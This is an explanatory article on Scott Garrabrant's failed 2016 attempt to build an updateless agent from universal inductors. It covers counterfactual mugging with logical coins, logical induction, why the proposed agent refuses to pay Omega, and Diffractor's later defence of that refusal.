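# Garrabrant's Failed Attempt at Updatelessness Using Universal Inductors

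## What is an updateless agent, and why did universal inductors look like a way to build one?

*A Failed Attempt at Updatelessness Using Universal Inductors* is a short technical note in decision theory that Scott Garrabrant, then a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), posted on the Intelligent Agent Foundations Forum in 2016. It describes a way to build an updateless agent, one that acts on the plan it would have chosen before learning anything, and explains why the agent does not work. Later researchers dropped the construction but kept working on the problem it exposed, which Garrabrant named logical updatelessness, and have found only partial solutions.

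### Counterfactual mugging

Much of the case for updatelessness comes from *Counterfactual Mugging* (2009), a thought experiment that Vladimir Nesov published on the forum LessWrong. Omega, an honest predictor that can work out what an agent would do even in situations that never arise, tosses a fair coin. If it lands tails, Omega asks the agent for $100. If it lands heads, Omega pays the agent $10,000, but only if the agent would have handed over the $100 after tails. The agent learns all this when the coin has already landed tails and Omega is asking for the money. The agent will never meet Omega again, so it has no reason to pay for the sake of its reputation.

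A policy is a rule that fixes an action for every observation the agent might make, and the two that matter here are paying after tails and refusing. Before the toss, the policy of paying is worth 0.5 × $10,000 − 0.5 × $100 = $4,950 on average, while refusing is worth $0 because no money changes hands however the coin lands. But once an agent that updates on its observations sees tails, it gives heads a probability of zero. It then expects paying only to lose it $100, so it refuses. Omega foresees the refusal, so this agent also gets nothing when the coin lands heads.

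If the agent knew about the game in advance, it could commit to paying. Nesov's example is a contract with a third party that takes $1,000 from the agent if it ever turns Omega down. But the agent gets no warning in this game, so its way of making decisions must itself make it pay.

A commenter under Nesov's post asked why the agent should expect Omega and not an opposite predictor, "No-mega", which gives $10,000 to exactly those agents who would have refused to pay Omega. Suppose an agent knows beforehand that it will meet one predictor or the other. On average, paying Omega earns $4,950 times the chance of meeting Omega, and refusing earns $10,000 times the chance of meeting No-mega, so paying is better if No-mega's chance is below about one third. The right policy therefore depends on the probabilities the agent started with, although the objection doesn't show that paying is wrong. This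 dependence will matter more when the coin flip is replaced by a mathematical fact.

### Choosing a policy from the prior

Five months after Nesov's post, Wei Dai's *Towards a New Decision Theory* (2009) proposed a decision theory under which an agent pays. It describes the agent as a program, S, that takes all its memories and sensory data as input and returns an output. Each world the agent thinks possible is another program, and some of these programs run S. The agent picks the output with the best expected consequences across all these worlds.

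After receiving its input, an ordinary Bayesian agent would rule out the worlds inconsistent with it and rescale the probabilities of the rest. Dai's agent skips that step. In counterfactual mugging, it sees that it has lost the toss but still counts both branches. Paying costs it $100 in this branch, but in the other, Omega gives it $10,000 if Omega predicts that it would pay, so it pays. The post did not yet use the name, but this was the first version of updateless decision theory (UDT), the view that an agent should follow the policy that looks best from its prior, even after observations have ruled out some possibilities.

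Dai's first version chose a single action rather than a whole policy. Diffractor (2024), in *UDT1.01: The Story So Far*, explains why that falls short. A predictor can base its payments on what the agent would do in several situations taken together. Suppose it pays only agents who would press the left button in one room and the right button in another. An agent that decides what to do in each room separately isn't guaranteed to choose the required pair, even though it wants the same thing in both rooms. Dai's later version fixes this by choosing the entire map from observations to actions at the start, then using what the agent observes to look up its action.

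*Toward Idealized Decision Theory* (Soares and Fallenstein, 2014) traces the idea to the philosopher David Gauthier's 1994 work on choosing among overall plans, and notes that another philosopher, Christopher Meacham, proposed a decision procedure much like Dai's in 2010. In support of the idea, the paper argues that an agent that chooses policies can always imitate one that updates, since "do whatever looks best given what I have just seen" is itself a policy. The reverse isn't true, so the agent that chooses policies does better where the two differ.

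Games involving predictors and coins are rare, so the usual reason to care about updatelessness is reflective stability, which means having no wish to rewrite one's own decision rule. Causal decision theory rates an action by what it brings about, and evidential decision theory rates it by what it is evidence for. LessWrong's reference page on *updateless decision theory* points out that both theories refuse when Omega asks for the money, though both would have agreed to the deal beforehand. An agent using either theory would therefore replace it if the agent could see the game coming and edit its own code. This is a practical problem for people who, like Diffractor, hope to design an artificial agent and prove things about it, because the proofs would be about a rule that the agent discards as soon as it can.

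The designer also can't rely on the agent to repair itself. Soares and Fallenstein consider a causal decision theorist that is about to face an exact copy of itself in a prisoner's dilemma. If it keeps its decision rule, both copies defect and each scores 1. It rewrites itself to cooperate with its copy, because then each scores 2. But the new rule covers only problems that begin after the rewrite. If a predictor made its forecast earlier, from the agent's original code, the rewritten agent still treats the forecast as something its choice can't affect, and it still does badly. Counterfactual mugging has the same timing problem, because the agent hears about it only after the coin toss. On this view, the agent has to be updateless from the beginning.

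### A coin made of mathematics

Dai's theory didn't specify how the agent forms beliefs about what other programs will do. The agent needs these beliefs to trace what follows from its output, because it can't run all the programs. Dai called this an open problem and assumed for the time being that the agent had a "mathematical intuition subroutine" to supply the probabilities. In September 2009, Nesov probed this gap in *Counterfactual Mugging and Logical Uncertainty* by replacing the coin in counterfactual mugging with a digit of π.

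In the new game, Omega says it has looked up the 10,000th decimal digit of π and found that it is 8. Because 8 is even, Omega asks the agent for $100. If the digit had been odd, Omega would have paid the agent $10,000, but only if the agent would have given up $100 on an even digit. A mathematical fact used in place of a coin flip is called a logical coin. An agent that has not computed the digit has every reason to treat odd and even as equally likely, like heads and tails, even though only one of them was ever possible.

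In the comments, Dai doubted that the new game made sense, since it was unclear what an agent would do "if the digit were odd" when it can calculate that the digit is even. Nesov's Omega finds the place in the agent's program where the result of the calculation enters, overwrites it with the opposite result, and runs the rest. Dai replied that the outcome then depends on how Omega makes the change, and he asked what change would make 0 an odd number. Nesov thought the two cases differ in degree, since the parity of 0 is connected to far more of what an agent knows than the parity of one distant digit is. Dai did accept one version as well defined, in which Omega works out what the agent would do if *told* that the digit is odd. That version is enough to raise the difficulty, at least if the agent believes Omega about the digit.

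A LessWrong user called cousin_it stated the difficulty most sharply in *Should logical probabilities be updateless too?* (2012). Imagine an AI that can't yet compute the millionth digit of π. Someone asks it to write a successor program, which will have as much computing power as it needs and will face counterfactual mugging with that digit as the coin. The AI collects the successor's winnings. It only has to decide whether the successor should pay when asked, which amounts to choosing whether to take a bet that wins $10,000 if the digit is odd and loses $100 if it is even. Any agent that considers odd and even about equally likely takes the bet. So the AI writes a successor that pays, even though the digit will be as obvious to the successor as 2 + 2 = 4.

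A single agent that grows more powerful over time, instead of building a successor, also has to pay, or it will wish that it had rewritten itself. It would need what cousin_it called a "logical prior", a fixed set of probabilities for mathematical statements that the agent keeps deferring to even after it has worked out which statements are true. cousin_it acknowledged that this is a strange requirement, because the agent would keep accepting bargains that only benefit copies of itself in worlds where arithmetic gives different answers.

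*Notes on logical priors from the MIRI workshop* (2013) tried to specify how such an agent should behave. It should inherit its logical prior from creators who lacked the power to compute the digit, and it should pay in a counterfactual mugging on that digit. But if someone offers it a straightforward bet on the same digit, it should calculate the answer. Without the requirement to calculate, an agent could easily qualify by being ignorant about everything.

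Standard probability theory can't supply a prior like this, as Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues (2016) argue in *Logical Induction*. Suppose the sentence "the 87,653rd digit of π is a 7" is true. Then "1 + 1 = 2" logically implies it, meaning only that the first is never true while the second is false. Under the laws of probability, if A implies B, then B is at least as probable as A. A perfect Bayesian is therefore as sure of the digit as it is that 1 + 1 = 2.

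Updatelessness therefore doesn't help a perfect Bayesian when the coin is logical. A UDT agent chooses using the beliefs it held before it learned how the coin fell, and with a physical coin those beliefs are split evenly. But a perfect Bayesian was never uncertain about the logical coin. Its prior already gives "the digit is even" a probability of 1, so by that prior, paying is worth −$100 and refusing is worth $0, the same as after updating.

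### Beliefs as market prices

*Logical Induction* offered the first really promising source of probabilities for mathematical statements that an agent has not yet settled. It treats these probabilities as prices in a stock market. Each sentence of a formal language has a share that is worth $1 if the sentence is true and nothing if it is false, and the share's price on day n is the reasoner's probability for the sentence on that day. For example, a price of 50 cents on Goldbach's conjecture means a probability of 50%.

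Alongside the market, a program called a deductive process lists more and more established sentences over time. In the standard example, the list for day n holds every theorem of Peano arithmetic (the usual axioms for whole numbers) that has a proof of at most n characters. Bets are settled as these theorems appear. A trader is a strategy that places orders each day based on the history of prices. Only efficient traders count, meaning those whose day-n strategy can be computed in a number of steps that grows no faster than some fixed power of n.

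A logical inductor is a computable sequence of prices that no efficient trader can exploit, meaning that no such trader can make unlimited gains from a limited stake. Suppose the price of "1 + 1 = 2" stays at 50 cents forever and a trader buys one share every day. If the sentence appears on the theorem list on day 10, the trader has put in about $5 by then and makes another 50 cents every day afterwards, so a market with that price is not a logical inductor.

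The definition also covers subtler mistakes. Suppose "A or B" is provable but neither A nor B is. A trader buys ten shares of A at 20 cents and ten of B at 30 cents, for $5 in all. Once "A or B" is on the list, at least one batch is worth $10 in every remaining truth assignment. The trader is then at least $5 up, even though nobody will ever settle A or B individually. The formal definition therefore uses the value of a trader's holdings in every truth assignment that the list has not yet excluded. The trader exploits the market if these values have a fixed lower bound but no upper bound.

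Traders' orders have to vary continuously with prices. Otherwise no price would work for a sentence that amounts to "my price today is below 50 cents", since traders would buy it at any price under 50 cents and sell it at any other. Continuous orders shift gradually from buying to selling, so at some price in between traders do neither. Garrabrant and colleagues use this to prove that a logical inductor exists for every deductive process. Very roughly, they merge an endless list of traders into one, admitting more of them each day, and set each day's prices so that the merged trader has nothing worth buying or selling.

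If an efficient program writes out a sequence of theorems, the inductor's price for the nth theorem on day n approaches 1, however long the proofs are. If the truth values in a sequence look random to every efficient method, the price approaches the right frequency. So if distant digits of π are hard to predict, the price of "the nth digit of π is a 7" on day n tends to about 10%, and the price of "the nth digit is even" to about 50%. Later, when the digit can feasibly be computed, the price moves to 0 or 1. These guarantees hold in the long run, with poor bounds on how long that is, and Garrabrant and colleagues call their algorithm "ultimately impractical". Still, it was a mathematically respectable reasoner that gave a logical coin even odds before settling on the answer.

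### Universal inductors

An ordinary logical inductor is awkward to use as a prior. UDT needs conditional probabilities to compare what would happen if the agent learned one fact with what would happen if it learned another. But a logical inductor's prices may violate the laws of probability at any finite stage, and obey them exactly only in the limit. The inductor also has one deductive process built in, which keeps supplying facts even if the agent wants to reason from a position before it learned them.

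Garrabrant's universal inductors, which he defined in 2016 after finishing the logical induction paper, remove both obstacles. A universal inductor is an infinite sequence of probability distributions P₁, P₂, P₃, … over infinite strings of zeros and ones. Two conditions pin it down:

- There is a program that computes Pₙ(σ) for every stage n and every finite string σ, where Pₙ(σ) is the probability at stage n that the infinite string begins with σ.
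- Read each bit as the truth value of an atomic sentence, so that a 1 in position k makes the kth sentence true. The probabilities that the distributions then give to sentences built from these atoms with "and", "or" and "not" must form a logical inductor over the empty deductive process, the one that never lists anything.

The empty process never produces a theorem that could settle a bet, so it never rules out any infinite string. A trader can still profit from predictable price changes by buying early and selling later at a higher price, but a universal inductor must prevent any efficient trader from making unlimited profit this way. In the limit, its distributions also dominate the universal semimeasure, an idealised prior that favours simple sequences.

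A universal inductor can be a genuine probability distribution and still be uncertain about arithmetic, despite the argument that a perfect Bayesian can't be, because it has to respect only the logic of "and", "or" and "not". One bit may stand for "1 + 1 = 2" and another for "the 87,653rd digit of π is a 7". These statements are linked through the axioms of arithmetic, but the definition of a universal inductor doesn't impose those axioms, so it allows strings in which the first bit is 1 and the second is 0.

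Conditioning turns a universal inductor into a logical inductor for a chosen theory. Some efficient rule matches the theory's atomic sentences to positions in the string, and at stage n we condition Pₙ on the theorems that the theory's deductive process has listed so far. The inductor is universal because the same distributions yield a logical inductor for Peano arithmetic when conditioned on its theorems, and one for ZFC, the standard axioms of set theory, when conditioned on the theorems of ZFC. *Logical Induction* contains the related result that conditioning a logical inductor on a new axiom yields a logical inductor for the enlarged theory. The 2016 note uses the name "UGI", for universal Garrabrant inductor, and takes its notation from Tsvi Benson-Tilsen, whose companion post *Training Garrabrant inductors to predict counterfactuals* uses the same name.

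Universal inductors appeal to anyone looking for a logical prior because theorems can play the part of observations. The distribution Pₙ, before any conditioning, corresponds to the agent's beliefs before the toss, and learning the theorem "the digit is even" corresponds to seeing tails. The agent in Garrabrant's note chooses by using Pₙ to rate every policy before its deductive process has listed any facts. If Pₙ gave half its probability to strings in which the bit for "the digit is even" is 1 and half to strings in which it is 0, paying would again be worth $4,950, and the agent would keep paying even after seeing a proof that the digit is even.

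Such an agent could still make ordinary bets sensibly. If it is offered one on the digit, the best policy according to Pₙ is to wait for the theorem and bet accordingly, as the workshop notes had asked. cousin_it had wondered what a formal logical prior could look like, and Pₙ was a computable candidate that nobody had to fill in by hand. The hope depends on one easily overlooked assumption, that a distribution which has received no theorems is therefore uncertain about the digits of π.

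## How does the proposed agent choose, and why does it fail?

That assumption is false. A universal inductor that has received no theorems can still be almost certain about a distant digit of π, and an agent that relies on it will turn Omega down. The flaw is in the probabilities the agent uses to decide. It is easiest to see after working through the decision for an ordinary coin, where the agent does what its designer hoped.

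### From bit strings to a choice

A universal inductor assigns probabilities over infinite bit strings. Garrabrant's construction treats each of these strings as a world, including the many that break the rules of arithmetic.

The agent has infinitely many versions, one for each stage n of a fixed universal inductor. Version n has a utility function Uₙ that scores every world. A program must be able to compute the score from n and the first f(n) bits of the world, where f is some computable function. This keeps the calculation finite even though the worlds are infinitely long. If f(n) = 3, for example, the agent has only eight possible beginnings to weigh. In Garrabrant's simplest example, utility is one bit of the world, so the agent scores 1 if a certain sentence is true and 0 if it is false.

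Each version has two parts. A deductive process outputs a list of logical facts, and a decision process picks a policy, a function that assigns one bit to each list the deductive process might output. In counterfactual mugging, the bit 1 can mean handing over the $100. The agent then outputs the bit that the policy assigns to the actual list. The decision process chooses the policy without using the actual list, which was supposed to make the agent updateless.

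To compare policies, the decision process needs a value for each. Some bits of a world describe the agent itself, including the policy that its decision process outputs, so a program can sort the worlds into cells, one for each policy. The agent then rates a policy by the average utility of the worlds in its cell, using the inductor's stage-n probabilities as weights. In reconstructed notation, with Cₙ(p) for the cell of policy p and W for a world drawn at random from Pₙ, the rating is

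Vₙ(p) = Eₙ[ Uₙ(W) | W ∈ Cₙ(p) ].

The decision process outputs the policy with the highest rating.

Garrabrant acknowledged many problems with this proposal, and said that similar ones fail in other ways. For instance, it is not obvious that worlds in which the agent happens to output a policy are a good guide to what would follow if it did. In the companion post, Benson-Tilsen proposed that traders take a possible action as input and predict its consequences, with the market scoring them on the action the agent actually takes. He thought this would probably produce spurious counterfactuals, which are false beliefs about an action that keep the agent from ever trying it.

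### The agent tosses a coin

Suppose the first bit of the world records whether a coin landed heads, and the second records whether the agent's policy is to pay after tails. The policy's action after heads makes no difference, because Omega doesn't ask for anything then. Suppose also that the probabilities at stage n are 50% that the coin landed heads and 60% that the agent's policy is to pay.

| First two bits | Coin and policy | Probability | Utility |
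|---|---|---|---|
| 11 | heads, pays after tails | 0.3 | 10,000 |
| 01 | tails, pays after tails | 0.3 | −100 |
| 10 | heads, refuses after tails | 0.2 | 0 |
| 00 | tails, refuses after tails | 0.2 | 0 |

Paying is rated (0.3 × 10,000 − 0.3 × 100) ÷ 0.6 = 4,950, and refusing is rated 0. The agent's 60% guess about its own policy cancels out, so it doesn't affect the result. The deductive process then outputs "tails", and the agent looks up "tails" in its policy and pays.

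An agent that conditioned on the list before choosing would rule out both rows with heads and refuse. It would use the same probabilities and utilities as the proposed agent, and differ only in choosing its policy after learning the facts instead of before.

### How the digits of π get into the prior

Now suppose the coin is a binary digit of π. Omega asks for money if the digit is 0 and pays out if it is 1. A sequence of bits in the world represents the digits in order. The agent follows the same procedure as before, and only the probability that the digit is 1 can change.

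Garrabrant's argument that it does change uses Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that produces a given string. The digits of π have very low complexity, because a short program can print them forever. A string that matches π for a very long time and then differs usually needs a longer program, because the program must also specify where the difference starts. So a reasoner that favours simple strings, given a long stretch of π, expects the digits of π to continue, even without any axioms of arithmetic.

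The universal semimeasure quantifies this preference for simplicity. *Solomonoff Induction* (Sterkenburg, 2026) constructs it from a universal machine, which reads a stream of input bits, prints a stream of output bits, and can imitate any other such machine. If the input bits are fair coin tosses, the semimeasure of a finite string σ, written M(σ), is the probability that the output begins with σ. It is only a "semi" measure because the machine sometimes stops printing, so the probabilities of a string's continuations can add up to less than the probability of the string itself. The tosses spell out any particular program of ℓ bits with probability 2^−ℓ, so strings with short programs get more probability.

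Suppose a program for π is 1,000 bits long. Then M gives every initial stretch of π a probability of at least 2^−1000, however long the stretch is. Pure chance produces the first N binary digits with probability 2^−N, which is smaller than 2^−1000 once N is above 1,000. By the 1,020th digit, the program's contribution is about a million times that of chance, and each further digit doubles the ratio.

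Garrabrant and colleagues proved that the limit of a logical inductor, P∞, dominates M, meaning that there is a constant C > 0 such that P∞(σ) > C × M(σ) for every finite string σ. In the example, every initial stretch of π therefore has a probability above C × 2^−1000 in the limit. Because this bound is the same for stretches of every length, the whole infinite string of π's digits also has some probability L > 0.

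An inductor that is given no theorems still assigns some probability to the string being π. A trader that Garrabrant and colleagues use in a related proof shows roughly why. The trader starts with $1 and bets on the string being π. When a share in "the string begins with the first N digits of π" costs less than 50 cents for some N, it buys one. It buys another when a share of this kind, perhaps for a larger N, costs less than 25 cents, then another at less than 12.5 cents, and so on, so it never spends more than its dollar. If the prices kept falling towards zero, the trader would collect an unlimited number of shares, each worth $1 in the world where the string is π. An empty deductive process never excludes that world, so the trader would exploit the market. No logical inductor allows this, so the prices can't fall to zero. Withholding theorems even helps the trader here, because no theorem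 can ever refute its bet.

If L is positive, conditioning on enough early digits makes the later ones nearly certain. Let q be the probability that the first N digits match π. Given that they do, the probability that all later digits also match is L ÷ q. As N grows, q shrinks towards L, so the ratio tends to 1.

Some departures from π are very simple. "Print π, but flip digit number 10^100" takes hardly more code than π itself, and the string it describes has positive probability. But the probabilities of all possible first departures add up to at most 1, so the total probability of a first departure after digit N must approach 0 as N grows, while L stays fixed.

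This is also why the proof needs only the dominance of P∞, not a particular notion of simplicity. Sterkenburg makes a similar criticism of Solomonoff induction, the method of prediction based on the universal semimeasure. He argues that its dominance guarantees good predictions, and doubts that Occam's razor adds anything to the explanation. Garrabrant's agent therefore can't be repaired by choosing a universal inductor that is biased against π, perhaps by using a machine on which every program for π is long. Every universal inductor dominates the semimeasure, so the bias could make L smaller and delay the agent's certainty, but not prevent it.

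Dominance doesn't make the inductor overconfident about real coins. Fair tosses follow a computable probability distribution, in which every string of N results has probability 2^−N. Sterkenburg uses dominance to prove that a predictor that mixes all the distributions in some class converges, with probability 1, to the right odds for data from any of them. The same reasoning applies to P∞. After enough tosses, it gives heads a probability close to 50% on the next one. It also gives the correct next digit of π a probability close to 1, given enough earlier digits.

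### The refusal

Suppose the first N digits of π have probability 0.001 in the limit and the whole string has probability 0.000999. Given those first N digits, the chance that all later digits match π is then 0.999. Omega picks one of the later digits, and its true value is 0, the losing one. The winning value can have a probability of at most 0.001, so paying is worth at most

0.001 × $10,000 − 0.999 × $100 = −$89.90.

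Refusing is worth $0, so the agent refuses. It chose its policy before its deductive process listed anything about the digit, as Garrabrant designed it to, but it still does what an updating agent would do.

If r is the probability the agent gives the winning digit, paying breaks even when $10,000 × r = $100 × (1 − r), which gives r = 1/101, or about 1%. The agent refuses to pay when r is below that, so it can refuse without being certain that it has lost. Omega's generous odds make the agent willing to pay when it thinks the winning digit is unlikely, but it still refuses once the inductor has effectively worked out that the digit is a losing one.

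The agent would reach the same answer if it chose before it had any facts, as an updateless agent is supposed to, instead of starting from the first N digits. This holds if the deductive process lists those digits along with the one Omega asks about. A policy has a separate entry for every possible list. The entry for a list that begins with the first N digits of π only affects what happens in strings that begin that way, and all other strings contribute the same amount whether the entry is "pay" or "refuse". In the example, setting it to "pay" adds at most 0.000001 × $10,000 − 0.000999 × $100 = −$0.0899 to the overall expectation. This is the earlier loss of $89.90 multiplied by 0.001, the probability of the opening digits, so it has the same sign.

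All these figures describe the limit P∞, but a real version of the agent uses some finite stage Pₙ. An early stage may still assign a probability near 50% to a hard-to-predict digit, as logical inductors do before they settle on an answer. An agent choosing at such a stage would value paying at about $4,950.

Garrabrant therefore made his claim about a "powerful" universal inductor. If the digit is the losing one, early versions of his agent pay and sufficiently late ones refuse, so computing for longer before choosing a policy makes the agent less updateless. The convergence theorems don't identify the stage when this change happens. Later researchers tried to use the early stages, but nothing in the 2016 construction keeps the agent at an early stage.

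### Theories and computations

Garrabrant thought the agent failed because a universal inductor represents uncertainty about which theory or model one is in, but the agent needed uncertainty about what a computation will output. The two are easy to confuse because both concern mathematics, and because the inductor treats a theorem as something it might or might not receive.

ZFC, for example, proves many things that Peano arithmetic can't, but both can prove each step of the calculation of a digit of π, and they give the same answer. An agent could therefore be completely unsure which of the two theories describes its world and still have no doubt about the digit. The only available theories that would give a different digit are ones in which the symbols don't have their usual meanings or basic arithmetic fails.

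A designer could leave π's early digits off the lists of facts, so that the agent has to consider every string in which the bit for Omega's digit is 0. The agent might then pay. But it would be hedging over worlds where that bit has nothing to do with π, and the probability it gave to the winning value would depend on which unrelated strings were simple. Omega's coin is the digit of π itself, so the agent would be uncertain about the wrong thing, even if it took the right action.

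Results in *Logical Induction* show the difference within a single inductor whose deductive process lists the theorems of Peano arithmetic. For any computable function f, however fast it grows, the inductor's probability at stage n that no proof of f(n) symbols or fewer derives a contradiction from the axioms tends to 1. A long enough search would settle each of these claims, so they are about computations. If the axioms are consistent, they can neither prove nor refute the general statement "Peano arithmetic is consistent", and Garrabrant and colleagues show that the inductor's probability for it converges to a value strictly between 0 and 1.

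Garrabrant's agent could therefore be updateless about an axiom. If Omega's coin were a sentence that the agent could neither prove nor disprove from its other axioms, and both answers kept a reasonable probability, the agent would keep paying at every later stage. Garrabrant thought this ability was mostly a distraction. He wanted an agent that could be updateless about the output of a computation, which he called logical updatelessness to distinguish it from updatelessness about axioms.

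Garrabrant made the same complaint about early work on logical uncertainty, much of which dealt with probability distributions over complete theories. A complete theory decides every sentence in its language. A distribution over complete extensions of Peano arithmetic assigns probability 1 to the correct value of every digit of π, as a perfect Bayesian would, because each extension contains all the theorems. Such a distribution describes what a reasoner should believe after thinking forever, but gives little guidance on what it should believe while it is still thinking. He thought this research had mostly distracted from later work on uncertainty about computations.

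A commenter under his post defended the older approach, arguing that nobody had really cared about complete theories for their own sake. The commenter saw them as a way to study questions about a halting oracle, an imaginary device that correctly answers whether any given program will ever stop. No program can do this in general, and a complete and true theory of arithmetic would contain all of the oracle's answers. The commenter thought guessing those answers was a helpful analogy for guessing the result of a very long computation, but agreed that researchers had been right to move on.

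The analogy works only for a reasoner with a fixed amount of time, which can't finish a thousand-year computation in an afternoon any more than it can consult an oracle. A reasoner that keeps computing can stay uncertain about some of the oracle's answers, because no amount of computation will reveal them, but it will eventually compute any given digit of π. A late stage of a universal inductor has had enough time to compute the digit before the agent chooses its policy.

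## Is it a mistake for the agent to use a digit it already knows?

Garrabrant counted the refusal as a failure, because an updateless agent is supposed to pay. Alex Appel, writing as Diffractor, defended the agent in May 2018. Appel starts from a case that *A Failed Attempt at Updatelessness Using Universal Inductors* leaves out, in which the digit is the winning one.

### A promise that costs nothing

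Diffractor's version of the game has smaller stakes. If a distant binary digit of π is 0, Omega asks the agent for $1. If the digit is 1, Omega gives the agent $2, provided the agent would have paid on a 0. The agent has already seen many of the first digits of π, so a late enough universal inductor is nearly certain of the distant digit. Suppose it gives the true value a probability of 99.9%.

If the true digit is 1, the policy of paying is worth 0.999 × $2 − 0.001 × $1 = $1.997, so the agent adopts it. Omega finds that the agent would pay if the digit were 0 and gives it $2, and the agent never has to pay. If the true digit is 0, the policy is worth 0.001 × $2 − 0.999 × $1 = −$0.997, so the agent refuses to pay and loses nothing.

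Over many games in which half the digits are 1, this agent earns about $1 a game, while an agent that always pays earns $0.50. Diffractor considers this the best possible outcome, in which the agent bluffs and Omega never gets to call the bluff.

The agent avoids deciding from an earlier standpoint in what the post *Two Types of Updatelessness* calls "mixed-upside" problems. Counterfactual mugging is one, because the benefit goes to versions of the agent in possibilities it has already ruled out. In "all-upside" problems, deciding from an earlier standpoint benefits the agent at the moment it decides. Diffractor's agent takes the $2 when it is the one receiving it, but won't pay to benefit a version of itself that it thinks doesn't exist.

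### Would the calculation come out differently too?

The obvious objection is that the agent promises to pay only because it has calculated that the digit is 1. Omega wants to know what the agent would do if the digit were 0. The same calculation would then presumably give 0 and the agent would refuse to pay, so Omega should keep its $2.

Nesov's example in *Counterfactual Mugging and Logical Uncertainty* is a program that pays if the 10,001st decimal digit of π is odd. The digit is 5, so the program pays, but it refuses if Omega overwrites the result of its parity test. Nesov recognised that a program might calculate the digit in obfuscated code, where the test is hard to find. He thought the meaning of Omega's question would determine which parts of the program to change.

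Diffractor replies that a universal inductor's probabilities come from a market that includes every efficient trading strategy, so there is no parity test to replace. Some traders calculate π with well-known algorithms and others with algorithms nobody has invented yet. Some calculate on encrypted data, some estimate the digits by random sampling, and some check their own working and return an error if anything has altered it. A group of traders could push the price of an obscure sentence to a number that encodes digits of π, for another trader to read. To make all of these methods give 0, Omega would have to change the facts they rely on, then the facts behind those, until it had changed all of mathematics.

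Diffractor compares this with a program that uses the singular value decomposition, a standard way of factorising a matrix. Nobody can say what the program would output if matrices had no such decomposition.

Omega could instead change only the most obvious calculations of π, so that some traders would get 0 while others still got 1. An agent that knew how Omega makes its changes could rewrite itself to pay exactly when it noticed this pattern. But Diffractor concedes that this works only if Omega simulates the rewritten agent. Omega might reason that if the digit were 0, the agent would have found out before the game and rewritten itself to refuse. In that case the agent gets nothing when the digit is really 1.

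Dai made a similar point under Nesov's post in 2009, arguing that if the reward were large enough, an agent that knew Omega's code would change itself in whatever way led Omega to the profitable answer. He concluded that no decision procedure could be reflectively stable across all games of this kind. Dai also suggested why an agent might pay. When its parity test returns "odd", the agent can't tell whether the digit is odd or the agent is inside Omega's simulation with an altered test, so it should act as if it didn't know the digit's parity. That reasoning is a problem for Diffractor's agent only if Omega can alter an inductor undetectably.

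Diffractor gives good reasons to doubt that Omega can, but doesn't prove that it can't. The obstacle is that Omega needs a rule for deciding which mathematical facts to change and which to keep, and "suppose the digit is 0" doesn't supply one. The number of traders isn't the obstacle, since an inductor needs only finitely many of them at any finite stage.

Commenters under *Should logical probabilities be updateless too?* proposed such a rule. If the digit is odd, then "if the digit is even, the agent pays" and "if the digit is even, the agent refuses" are both true, because an implication with a false premise is always true. Omega could find the shortest proof of each and believe the statement whose proof is shorter. This gives a definite answer without altering anything. One commenter objected that there might be a very short proof of the digit's value, which could make it impossible for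 the agent to arrange a shorter proof that it pays. The agent could then lose money merely because the digit's value was easy to prove.

### Two inductors with the same beliefs

Diffractor makes the same kind of complaint using two inductors, A and B. The true digit is 1, and both assign that digit a probability near 100%. Most of the money in A belongs to traders that calculate π in obscure ways that Omega's changes don't affect, while most of the money in B belongs to traders that the changes do affect.

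Omega now supposes that the digit is 0. The altered A still gives 1 a high probability, so the agent that uses it adopts the policy of paying. The altered B gives 0 a high probability, so the agent that uses it refuses. Omega therefore pays $2 to the first agent and nothing to the second, although the two agents actually have the same beliefs about the digit and choose the same policy. Diffractor calls the game unfair because the reward depends on how an agent thinks instead of on what it does.

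The discussion under *Two Types of Updatelessness* reaches a similar view and tentatively distinguishes two cases. If Omega copies an agent and shows the copy evidence that the agent might have expected to see, the agent should care how the copy responds. If Omega gives the copy a completely different prior, the agent can't be expected to do well, just as it couldn't if Omega edited its mind in any other way.

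By that standard, Diffractor's complaint is sound against an Omega that tampers with traders, but it doesn't apply to one that only works out what the agent would do if *told* that the digit is 0. Dai accepted this second version as well defined. Both agents have adopted the policy of paying when they hear "0", so the bluff works in this fair version of the game and both receive $2.

The claim that counterlogicals don't exist may also rule out reasoning that agents need, though. *two alternatives to logical counterfactuals*, which criticizes the whole idea, describes a robot that knows its own source code and believes it can choose between actions X and Y. It chooses X, and when it later simulates the code, the simulation chooses X too. To ask what would have happened after Y, the robot has to suppose that the same code gives a different output. That is as mathematically impossible as a different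 digit of π, yet an agent seems to need suppositions like it whenever it compares its options. Omega's game is a hard case of this general problem in decision theory.

### Looking before choosing a policy

Diffractor also argues that an agent often has good reason, even in advance, to learn more before choosing a policy. For example, suppose the game uses an ordinary coin with results 1 and 0, and the same payments of $2 and $1. Before the game, the agent can look at an auxiliary bit, which is equally likely to be 1 or 0 and matches the coin 75% of the time.

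An agent that always pays earns 0.5 × $2 − 0.5 × $1 = $0.50 on average. Suppose it looks first and pays only if the auxiliary bit is 1. It then earns

0.5 × (0.75 × $2 − 0.25 × $1) = $0.625.

The agent that looks first gains by not paying in the games where the auxiliary bit is 0, because paying in those games is worth 0.25 × $2 − 0.75 × $1 = −$0.25.

Diffractor generalises the example. Let x be what the agent might learn, p a policy, and R(p) the reward for following it. If the reward depends only on the chosen policy and on facts other than x, then

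E[ maxₚ E( R(p) | x ) ] ≥ maxₚ E[ R(p) ].

The left side is the average reward for learning x and then choosing a policy, and the right side is the reward for choosing without learning x. The left side can't be smaller, because whatever the agent learns, it can still choose the policy it would have chosen otherwise. This is the usual proof that free information never lowers expected reward, applied to policies instead of actions. The proof assumes ordinary probabilities, so, as Diffractor notes, it doesn't quite cover logical inductors.

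The answer depends on how Omega decides whether to give the reward. When the coin lands on 1, Omega has to suppose that it landed on 0, and the calculation above assumes that Omega leaves the auxiliary bit as it was. If Omega instead imagines that the auxiliary bit was also 0, an agent that pays only after seeing a 1 never receives the $2. It still loses $1 whenever the auxiliary bit is 1 and the coin is 0, which happens in one game out of eight, so it loses $0.125 a game on average. Always paying still earns $0.50 a game, so the agent should choose its policy before it looks at the auxiliary bit.

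A digit of π is like a coin whose auxiliary bit is always right. With perfect accuracy, the agent that looks first would earn 0.5 × $2 = $1 a game, the same as Diffractor's inductor. But the auxiliary bit would then never be 1 when the coin is 0, which is the combination Omega has to imagine. The inequality therefore doesn't determine whether the agent should use its calculation of the digit. It applies only if Omega leaves that calculation unchanged while supposing a different digit, and this assumption contradicts the original objection.

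Many cases fall between a weak clue and a full calculation. The comments under *Two Types of Updatelessness* discuss a coin that depends on whether a large pseudorandom number is prime. The agent could run any number of quick tests that raise or lower its probability that the number is prime, with no obvious point to stop and choose its policy.

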